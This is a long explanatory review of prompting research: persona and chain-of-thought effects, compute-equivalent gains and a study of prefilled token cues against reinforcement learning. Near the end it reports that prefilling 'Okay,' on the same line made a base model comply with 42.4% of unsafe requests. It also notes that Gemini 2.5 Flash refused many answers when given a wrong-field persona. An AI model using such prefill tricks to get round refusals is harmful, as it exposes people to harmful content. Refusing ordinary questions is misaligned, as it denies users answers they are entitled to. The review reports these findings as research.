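Most of these studies compare different models at one time. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared three pairs of models, each an older model and its successor. They asked each model to write 195 Python functions taken from real projects. They concluded that prompting techniques "age" differently in each family. GPT models gained less from them in the newer version, while Qwen models continued to gain.

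The table gives the average number of functions solved over three runs. The prompt in the last column contains two correct examples with explanations, two deliberately wrong explanations, and an instruction to think step by step. The examples are labelled data, so only the step-by-step column counts as cheap prompting.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Two examples | Right and wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
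| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 76.3 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

The Qwen result is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Adding two examples lowered Qwen2's score by four functions and raised Qwen2.5's by fewer than two. The newer model responds better to examples, but it can't have "continued" to benefit, because the older one did worse with them.

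Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have internalised what structured prompts used to add, but the scores don't fit that explanation well. If training had absorbed the benefit of the examples, GPT-4o's score with a plain prompt should have risen towards the 90 functions that GPT-3.5 solved with the examples. It rose by one function, and the gain from the examples shrank because GPT-4o did worse with them than GPT-3.5 had. GPT-4o solved only about 42% of the tasks, so saturation doesn't explain the smaller gain either. GPT-4o also gained nearly eight functions from the prompt with right and wrong examples, slightly more than GPT-3.5 did.

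The decline in gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o may not be real. Rudyk and colleagues found that the examples added 4.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 1.3 for GPT-4o. An earlier study by Khojah and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the same examples on the same 195 tasks and measured a gain of 3.9 points. With that figure, the decline is only 0.4 points.

The step-by-step instruction helped only the oldest Mistral model. In each of the other five, it lowered the score by one to three functions. The plain prompt asks for a function in one code block but doesn't stop a model from reasoning around the code or in its comments, so this baseline may include some reasoning too. A program is also already a written sequence of steps, so asking for steps may add little, even for a model that never reasons unless asked.

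The Mistral pair is the least useful for judging what a new version changes, because one model has 7 billion weights and the other has 123 billion. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not cover the reasoning models that programmers use now.

### A new model against an old tool

Researchers also build tools around language models, with several prompts, automatic checks and sometimes several agents. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Survives the Next Model?* whether a newer model could do the same work with one prompt. For each of 35 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, they had a language model write a prompt for the paper's task and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added at least one example input and output but didn't refine the prompts or let the model run code.

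The single prompt beat the published tool for 13 papers, lost for 13, and had mixed results for nine. The paper's headline range for the prompt's success rate is 37% if the mixed results are excluded from the wins and 63% if they are included. For one code-generation tool, built on GPT-4.1 mini, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 61.9% to 78.9%.

The comparison changes both the model and the method, so it doesn't show that the tools have become useless. The published scores come from running the tools on older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and Salsabil and colleagues didn't run them on Sonnet 4.6. A tool that lifted an old model from 40% to 60% might lift a new one from 70% to 80%. The new model alone would then beat the old model with the tool, even though the tool would still add ten points to the new model's score.

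They did test a weaker form of this question, using a second version of each prompt that described the paper's method as steps for the model to follow. It did better than the simple version for 12 papers and worse for 14, with mixed results for the other nine. So describing the method gave no consistent advantage, but many of the tools depend on running programs, which a model can't reproduce from a description.

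Saturation explains some of the wins. The single prompt beat every tool on HumanEval, the problems OpenAI used to test Codex in 2021, but several of the tools had already scored above 90%. The problems are also old enough that both the old models and the new one could have been trained on them. The budget of $15 per paper adds some noise, since it covered only part of the dataset for 20 of the papers.

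The kind of tool made a large difference. The single prompt beat all three tools that generate many solutions and select among them, and five of the nine that break a task into reasoning steps. It beat only one of the eight that supply extra information, such as how the parts of a program depend on one another. One of those eight, a detector for a particular security flaw in financial contracts written as code, had an F1 score of 88.5, while the best single prompt scored 40. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because training can teach a model to plan and consider alternatives but can't teach it facts about a program it has never seen.

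### Experts, toddlers and tips

Another popular technique is to tell the model that it is an expert. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended something like it. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, tested this on six models with the GPQA questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry.

No expert persona reliably improved a model's score on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain on that benchmark was 9.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the persona of a young child who sometimes mixes things up. On MMLU-Pro, only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved significantly with an expert persona, gaining 8.9 points with that of an engineering expert. With so many combinations of model and persona, a few odd results are likely by chance.

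Some personas also made models perform worse. Telling a model to be a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to play an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually saying it lacked the expertise.

Lennart Meincke, who worked on all four reports, told the magazine that people had expected personas to help when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today". The experiment doesn't test that, because it includes no model from before 2024. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, listed in Ariel and colleagues' survey, had already found that personas made no significant difference in most cases, so there may have been no gain for training to replace. According to Wharton Generative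 AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, the third Wharton report also found no significant improvement on difficult benchmarks from offering tips or making threats.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports accuracy 12–44% higher across 20 models when the prompt combines an expert role with step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains in mathematics. Preet and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the role caused these gains. In the models without a reasoning mode, their step-by-step prompt added 4.41 points alone and 4.25 when combined with the engineer's role.

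A persona may still be useful for long written answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks based on real role-play conversations, with and without the persona. The persona gave the answers more expert depth, even after controlling for length. It also made all eight models worse at following exact instructions, by 17 to 30 points, and led them to add more real-world details that the task didn't support.

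## How much extra training would give the same gain as a prompt?

In models from 2020 to 2023, asking for written reasoning improved scores on some maths problems at least as much as nine times the training compute would have. On most questions about general knowledge or common sense, it helped no more than about twice the compute would have. Both estimates come from Davidson and colleagues, who in December 2023 converted the gains from many prompting and fine-tuning methods into equivalent increases in training compute. There seems to be no comparable estimate for a prompt on a current model, or for prompt repetition on any model.

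### Turning a score into training compute

Five percentage points may be easy to gain on one benchmark and very hard on another. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) gets around this by using training compute as the unit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score, p, without the method.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, but with the method.
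3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the method.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′ / C.

A CEG of 5 means that the method raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have, and a CEG of 1 means no gain. The definition assumes that, for both C and C′, developers choose the best balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running new experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with the method outscored a larger model without it, preferably from the same family. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a minimum for the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

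### Nine times the compute on school maths

The main estimate for chain of thought uses Wei and colleagues' results for three versions of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. All three were trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the largest took 540/62 ≈ 9 times as much as the middle one.

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 9.6% to 29.9%. The 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% when it answered directly, so the prompt raised the smaller model's score more than a ninefold increase in training compute did.

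A plain PaLM with nine times the compute still scored 12 points below the prompted model's 29.9%, and Wei and colleagues had no larger one to test, so nine times is only a minimum. If each further ninefold increase had added 8.3 points, as this one did, matching the prompt would have taken about 200 times the compute. The true figure could be much lower, because the gains were growing with model size, and the earlier step from 8 to 62 billion weights had added only 4.7 points.

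Such extrapolation gave Davidson and colleagues some estimates that they thought were implausibly high. For a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers, a straight line through the plain scores gave a CEG of 1,700 on the MATH benchmark. The CEG rose to 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote over many answers.

The estimate of "about 9" is closer to the actual value on some benchmarks than on others. It is close on MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, where the 62-billion-parameter model scored 80.3% with chain of thought and the 540-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% without it. The table extends the comparison to other benchmarks that Wei and colleagues ran on these two models. The estimates below 9 are not from Davidson and colleagues, and they assume that the score without chain of thought rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two sizes.

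| Benchmark | 62B, direct | 62B, chain of thought | 540B, direct | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | over 9 |
| Sports (plausible or not) | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | over 9 |
| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | about 9 |
| Dates | 29.8 | 44.7 | 49.0 | about 5 |
| StrategyQA | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | about 3 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | about 1.7 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | below 1 |

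Davidson and colleagues' summary table lists chain of thought as having a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 9 "on many benchmarks", but that describes only the top of this range. Their procedure favours high values because, for each benchmark, they keep the pair of models with the highest CEG. They also warn that researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their own method does best.

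### When more training hardly helps

The highest estimate for chain of thought, a factor of over 67, comes from puzzles in which the model joins the last letters of the two words in a name. The 8-billion-weight version of PaLM solved more than 18% of these puzzles with chain of thought, while the 540-billion-weight version solved 7.6% without it.

This result depends as much on how little training helped as on how much the prompt did. Without chain of thought, a 67-fold increase in compute raised the score only from 2.6% to 7.6%. When extra training barely improves a score, any method that does improve it will have a large CEG. METR (2026) points out a similar limit in another measure, the cost of reaching a fixed score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. The CEG is undefined if no plain model can match the prompted one. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate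 for many programs that let a model browse the web or run code.

The gains from putting solved examples in the prompt vary by a similar amount. On PhysicalQA, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and several examples outscored a 13-billion-weight version with one example. On CoQA, it outscored the 13-billion-weight version with no examples. Both results give a CEG of about 2. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the smaller model with several examples outscored the 175-billion-weight version with none, which gives a CEG of over 26.

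A prompt can also help a lot when a model's default behavior is wrong for the task. When human raters judged how well versions of GPT-3 followed instructions, prompting improved the ratings more than a 130-fold increase in model size did. A base model like GPT-3 may continue an instruction instead of carrying it out, and a larger one may just write a better continuation.

The gain from a prompt also depends on the size of the model. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest PaLM model's score from 4.9% to 4.1%, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) there was below 1. A CEG measured on one model may therefore not hold for a model ten times larger.

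### Smaller gains in better-trained models

PaLM probably makes chain of thought look better than it was, because Google trained the largest version on too little text for its size. The usual model of training, which Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, use as their starting point, predicts a model's average error at guessing the next token:

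L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Enlarging a model without training it on more text shrinks only the middle term. As the compute budget increases, the error is lowest when N and D grow at similar rates, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight.

The largest PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per weight. By the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight, the same compute could have trained a model with about 145 billion weights on 2.9 trillion tokens, and that model would probably have scored higher. The figure of 9 could therefore be too high, even though it was meant as a minimum, because the prompted 62-billion-weight model should have been compared with this stronger model.

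For this reason, Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate from results that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for models with 52 and 175 billion weights. Davidson and colleagues expected these models to be better trained. They drew a line through the two models' scores without chain of thought, then used it to find how large a model would have to be to match the 52-billion-weight model's score with chain of thought.

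| Benchmark | CEG of chain of thought |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| ARC, harder questions | 1.5 |
| ARC, easier questions | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 1.2 |

The eighth benchmark, AQuA, gave a meaningless CEG of 0.05 because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. The line therefore slopes downwards, and a higher score corresponds to a smaller model. Yet chain of thought helped most on this benchmark, raising the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

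It isn't clear how much of the drop from 9 to less than 2 comes from better training, because the choice of questions may explain much of it. AQuA is the only maths benchmark among the eight, and Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought does little outside mathematics and symbolic tasks. Even in the PaLM family, whose largest model was undertrained, chain of thought improved StrategyQA results only about as much as tripling the training compute would.

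These were not reasoning models, and reasoning models gain much less from such prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote a short opening into the model's reply. In four base models, this raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. In Qwen3 models that were already reasoning, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so its CEG there would be about 1.

### What reasoning training was worth

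Companies now train models to reason. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI estimated how much ordinary training this reasoning training replaces for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve. A simple curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

where a and b are fitted constants. They then found the compute C′ at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond the result was about 9. OpenAI probably spent less than 20% more compute on o1 than on GPT-4o, so reasoning training was a far cheaper way to get this improvement than a larger model.

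If scores rise with compute along an S-curve from 0% to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes nearly four times as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 55%. Small errors in a high score can therefore change the CEG a lot.

Ho and Berg also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. Across both companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

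Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so the effect of the training can be separated from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

A step-by-step prompt also makes a model write for longer, so the split is some evidence, though weak, of how much of a reasoning model's advantage a prompt could provide. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the length by another 10 to 20, and a model without the training might not have used so many tokens well.

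Ho and Berg call several parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had few models to fit the curve to, and some of the benchmark questions may have been in the training data. They weren't sure which model OpenAI had built o3 on, or whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from 3.5 only in its reasoning training. Their curve also counts improvements from better training methods as gains from compute. This makes extra compute look more useful than it was, so their estimate of the CEG of reasoning training could be too low.

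The CEG also depends on how many tokens the model may use when it answers, so a measured CEG holds only for the token budget used. Larger thinking budgets tended to give Claude 3.7 Sonnet larger CEGs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in newer models when they allowed repeated attempts and 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as benchmarks usually do. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, scores kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets.

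### No newer estimate in 2026

Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI covers the available estimates of progress in training methods. For post-training, it lists only Davidson and colleagues' survey, the estimate for early reasoning models, and Anthropic's informal figure of threefold progress per year, which the company gave no reasoning for. Ho explains that AI companies publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work up to September 2026, includes no later estimate of the CEG of reasoning training.

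"Nine times the training compute" is less clear than it was in 2023, because developers can now spend that compute on pretraining or on reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in small models that play chess. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They started the reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining to see which division of the compute worked best.

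When models had one attempt at each puzzle (pass@1), reinforcement learning helped throughout, and its best share of the total budget rose as that budget grew, from 5% to 32% in the model with 20 million weights. With 16 attempts (pass@16), reinforcement learning did little for the larger models, and more pretraining often worked better. A prompt could therefore have different CEGs when measured against pretraining and reinforcement learning, and both could change with the number of attempts.

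### How many questions pay for a training run?

A prompt costs nothing in training, but it adds to the cost of every answer. Roberts and colleagues use the standard approximations that training takes 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes 2. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

- Training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
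- Reading a 200-token question a second time takes 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 200 = 2.8 × 10¹³.
- Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴.

A training run nine times as large needs an extra 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to produce about 360 billion answers with reasoning, or to read 1.8 trillion questions a second time. A service that handles a billion questions a day would take about a year to use that many operations on reasoning, or about five years if it instead read every question twice.

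The larger model also costs more to run. If its developers increase both the weights and the training tokens threefold, it has 210 billion weights, and every token it reads or writes takes three times as many operations. Suppose a bare answer takes 10 tokens. The cost per question is then:

| Model and method | Operations per question |
|---|---|
| 70B, direct answer | 2.9 × 10¹³ |
| 70B, question read twice | 5.7 × 10¹³ |
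| 210B, direct answer | 8.8 × 10¹³ |
| 70B, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

The larger model saves about 8 × 10¹³ operations per question compared with the smaller one that reasons, so it would need to answer roughly 620 billion questions before it recovered the cost of its training. It would never recover that cost against a smaller model that reads the question twice, because it costs more per question as well. (That comparison would matter only if a second reading were worth ninefold training, and no one has shown that it is.)

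Counting operations understates how much hardware time reasoning takes, because models write tokens much more slowly than they read them. Writing 1,000 tokens occupies the hardware for far more than five times as long as reading 200. A company that expects heavy use could also avoid some of the larger model's running cost by training a smaller model for longer. Roberts and colleagues found this to be the better choice when each question needs many attempts, although their models all had fewer than a billion weights.

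A training run nine times as large is also an inefficient way to improve one kind of answer. Davidson and colleagues describe small models that wrote programming puzzles, solved them, and then trained on the solutions that a program had verified. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute, and its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on a coding benchmark was over 22. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.04% would be 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, the compute needed for 18 million answers with reasoning. A large service handles that many in a day. The result may not carry over to larger models, but it shows that the alternative to a prompt is often a small amount of targeted training.

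For someone with a few hundred questions, the prompt is much cheaper than any of these. Few organisations can afford a training run nine times as large, but anyone with access to a model can change its prompt. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues want developers to leave a safety buffer when judging a model's capabilities.

### The same CEG can be worth more or less

A prompt may raise a model's score on one benchmark as much as nine times the training would, but it doesn't improve the model as much overall. The letter puzzle is a clear example, since a model 67 times larger is far more useful than a better way to join letters. Even chain of thought, one of the broader prompting methods, helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. A larger training run tends to improve a model at most things, including tasks no one thought to test.

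In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates how broad that improvement is. "Effective compute" counts better training methods as if they were additional compute. Greenblatt guesses that ten times as much effective compute moves a model up by slightly more than one standard deviation among people in a given profession, which would take it from the middle to roughly the top sixth. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE and 0.5 on the SAT. Greenblatt calls the argument speculative, but no prompt described here has improved scores across such different exams.

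Reasoning training falls between the two. Ho and Berg found some improvement on about nine in ten of the benchmarks they examined, but hardly any on guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had been two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, in which models get only five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks.

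Prompting and training can be combined, because a larger model can also use the prompt. On GSM8K, chain of thought alone added 20.3 points to the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and the ninefold increase in training alone added 8.3. Together they added 47.3 points, far more than the sum of 28.6. However, Davidson and colleagues expect several methods aimed at the same task to have a combined compute-equivalent gain (CEG) well below the product of their separate CEGs.

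### What an estimate for prompt repetition would take

Greenblatt estimates that repeating a maths problem in the prompt lengthens a capable model's time horizon by about 0.4 doublings. This is the closest estimate to a compute-equivalent gain for repetition, but it compares the gain with progress over time, which reflects better methods and data as well as more compute.

To measure the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from repeating a question, researchers would need a family of models that differ only in training compute, with that compute divided well between model size and training data at every level. They would test each model with one copy of the question and with two. The models would have to answer immediately, ideally with the start of the answer already supplied, because repetition adds almost nothing when a model reasons in writing.

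If the plain score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, and repetition adds g points, then

CEG = 10^(g / s)

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, repetition added an average of 3.1 points when Qwen2.5-32B answered directly. Their results don't include s, the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in training compute. If s were 15, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would be about 1.6. If the 3.1-point gain were uncertain by two points either way, the CEG could be anywhere between 1.2 and 2.2, so the researchers would need thousands of questions to tell a useful gain from a negligible one.

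The choice of questions would matter just as much. Repetition raised one model's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list from 21% to 97%, but the same model might gain almost nothing on an ordinary benchmark. If larger models also fail at the list task when the list appears only once, the CEG for that task could be enormous or undefined.

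## Can a prompt match reinforcement learning on the same model?

A prompt can match reinforcement learning in small base models on some benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that supplying the first two tokens of the reply raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. But full post-training raises the same base model's score to about 96%, and supplying the two tokens doesn't improve the fully trained model. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add new skills or only makes a model's existing solutions more reliable.

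### Two tokens against a training run

The comparison covers two base models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. The trained version of Olmo is the Allen Institute's RL-Zero model for maths. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen version themselves on 7,500 competition problems. Neither version had supervised fine-tuning.

The untrained copies got a prefilled opening, which Wang and colleagues call a token cue. Olmo's cue is a full stop and a blank line, together one token, followed by "Okay". Qwen's is "Alright,". The prompts already told both models to work step by step, so the cue's gain is in addition to any gain from that instruction.

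The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over 32 replies per problem.

| Benchmark | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, RL | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
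| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On Qwen, the cue matched or slightly beat training on all five maths benchmarks. On Olmo, training did better on the harder benchmarks, by 12 points on AIME 2024 (which has only 30 problems) and 5 on OlympiadBench. The cue had a large lead on GSM8K, but this is weak evidence of greater mathematical skill. The trained Olmo solved 97% of those problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score of 60.5% probably reflects unreliable replies.

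The cue lowered Qwen's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 3.7 points, while reinforcement learning on maths problems raised it by 2.4. Wang and colleagues had chosen the cue using maths problems, so it may not suit programming. With a different prompt and the cue they had selected for that prompt, Qwen's HumanEval score rose from 83.1% to 87.4%.

### Finding the cue without an answer key

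The search for a cue uses no labelled data:

1. Find the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model is most likely to write by itself, averaged over 100 practice problems.
2. For each opening, sample 16 replies to each of 30 problems and collect the final answers.
3. Measure how much the 16 answers to a problem disagree.
4. Keep the opening with the least disagreement, averaged over the 30 problems.

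The measure of disagreement is entropy. If p(a) is the share of replies that give answer a, then

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Sixteen identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and sixteen different answers have 4 bits. Olmo's answers averaged 1.46 bits without a cue and 0.44 bits with the selected cue.

The method works if correct replies converge on one answer while wrong ones scatter. Low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can also repeat the same wrong answer, but here it was a good guide. When Wang and colleagues later scored 500 openings against the answer key, the best reached 78.4% and the selected cue 77.3%.

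The search takes 20 × 30 × 16 = 9,600 replies, which is a lot for one user but fewer than training needs. Each step in Wang and colleagues' own training runs used 512 replies. Standard training needed about 100 steps (roughly 51,000 replies) to bring Olmo to the accuracy that the cue gave at once, and about 50 steps (roughly 26,000 replies) for Qwen. Once found, a cue adds only two tokens to each answer, plus any extra text the model then writes.

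### What the training changed

Reinforcement learning could make a good opening more likely, or it could change how the model continues after one. To see which, Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same text so far and compared their probabilities for the next token, v, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_RL(v) × log( p_RL(v) / p_base(v) )

The divergence between the two models is zero when they agree exactly. It was largest at the first two tokens of the reply and small after that. Training had raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

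Small differences at each later token could still add up over a reply of several thousand tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore had one Olmo model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other write the rest.

| Opening by | Rest by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7 |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1 |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7 |

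Accuracy depended mainly on which model wrote the opening. The base model did as well as the trained model when given the trained model's opening, and the trained model lost almost all its advantage when given the base model's.

Two further experiments support this. When the researchers supplied the cue during reinforcement learning, accuracy started high and training added little. They also edited a single weight matrix in the last layer so that the model wrote the cue by itself about 95% of the time. This recovered most of the gain, though such an edit seems unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics.

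Without a cue, Olmo's accuracy depended heavily on how its reply began. Of 2,000 replies, 29% began with a full stop and a blank line, and 72% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a single line break, and only 25% of those were correct. After a single line break, the model often wrote "Answer" and gave a result immediately, or wrote "Problem" and restated the task. The base model could already solve most of these problems, but it used the less accurate opening more often.

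### More than longer replies

The cue lengthened Olmo's average reply from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. Several controls limit how much of the gain this could explain. Some other openings produced replies about twice as long as the cued ones but scored lower than using no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut every reply off at the same length, the cued replies scored higher at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens and above.

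They also tried ten openings with randomly drawn tokens. All ten made the replies longer, and accuracy ranged from 27% to 47%, compared with 42% with no cue. With majority voting, Olmo needed nine uncued replies, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of one cued reply.

The exact wording mattered less. The full stop and blank line scored 76.9% with "Okay" and 76.6% without it, while "Okay" without the blank line scored 74.9%.

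Not every base model has such a cue. The scoring program could find no answer in 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies, and the best opening tested raised accuracy only from 0.5% to 2.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematical text, already wrote out solutions without a cue, and the best openings added two or three points.

### The distance to a finished assistant

The finished versions of Olmo and Qwen, which went through full post-training, show how much further the same base models can go on MATH-500.

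| Model | No cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 42.2 | 77.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 72.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 87.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 96.8 | 96.8 |

The cued Olmo base model still scores 19 points below the Think model. This gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the Think model also went through fine-tuning and preference tuning.

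The cue still helped the finished Qwen model when its reasoning mode was off, though it roughly doubled the length of the replies. It did not help when the mode was on. Most assistants that companies now sell also run with reasoning on, and they are much larger than the models in these tests.

### "Chicken" and "duck duck goose"

Wang and colleagues looked in the training text for an explanation of how "Okay" affects the model. The data for the middle stage of Olmo's training include 148,607 written-out solutions generated by other models, and about 83% of them begin with "Okay".

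To test whether this pairing matters, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the data and repeated that stage of training from the same starting point, with the same data order and random seed. When responses opened with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500, and the model trained on the edited text scored 37.2%. Asked to factor an algebraic expression, the first model generated a problem about chicken nuggets, while the second began its solution "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression". In ordinary sentences, the second model still used "chicken" to mean a bird or a food.

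These scores are low because the training was short. With the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for a model trained on the unedited text.

"Okay" still worked after the edit, with accuracy at 38.3%. It had already helped before this stage of training, so the model must have learned the association partly from earlier text. To break the association, the researchers had to give the word a new use by changing the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large set of short questions and answers. The model then responded to the opening "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

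They next tried the same kind of edit on an instruction in the prompt, with no prefilled reply. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" (a children's game) in the training text.

| Instruction | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4 | 16.5 |

After the edit, the nonsense instruction worked about as well as the familiar one. The familiar instruction also improved, by 2.7 points, so a little of the gain may come from something other than the new pairing.

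"Think step by step" works on a person because the person understands it. These results show that a phrase can have the same effect on a model without describing any way of thinking, as long as it appeared next to worked solutions in the training text. Meaning can still play a part, since people write "step by step" before worked solutions because of what the phrase means.

The model also seems to carry such associations over to similar words. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the 148,607 solutions, yet as a cue it scored 30.4%, close to the 31.9% for "Okay". But details a person would ignore can greatly change the output. When Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo base model 200 unsafe requests, it produced harmful content in 0.2% of replies that opened with a blank line and "Okay", and in 42.4% of those that opened with "Okay," on the same line.

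The editing experiments cover two base models, Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, and the instruction test covers only Olmo. A large assistant model trained extensively to follow instructions may depend less on particular phrases.

### Does reinforcement learning add any ability?

If training mainly makes a good opening more likely, the base model should solve nearly the same problems as the trained model when it gets enough attempts. This holds on MATH-500, where Olmo's base model, without a cue, solved 94.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the RL-Zero model solved 97.6%.

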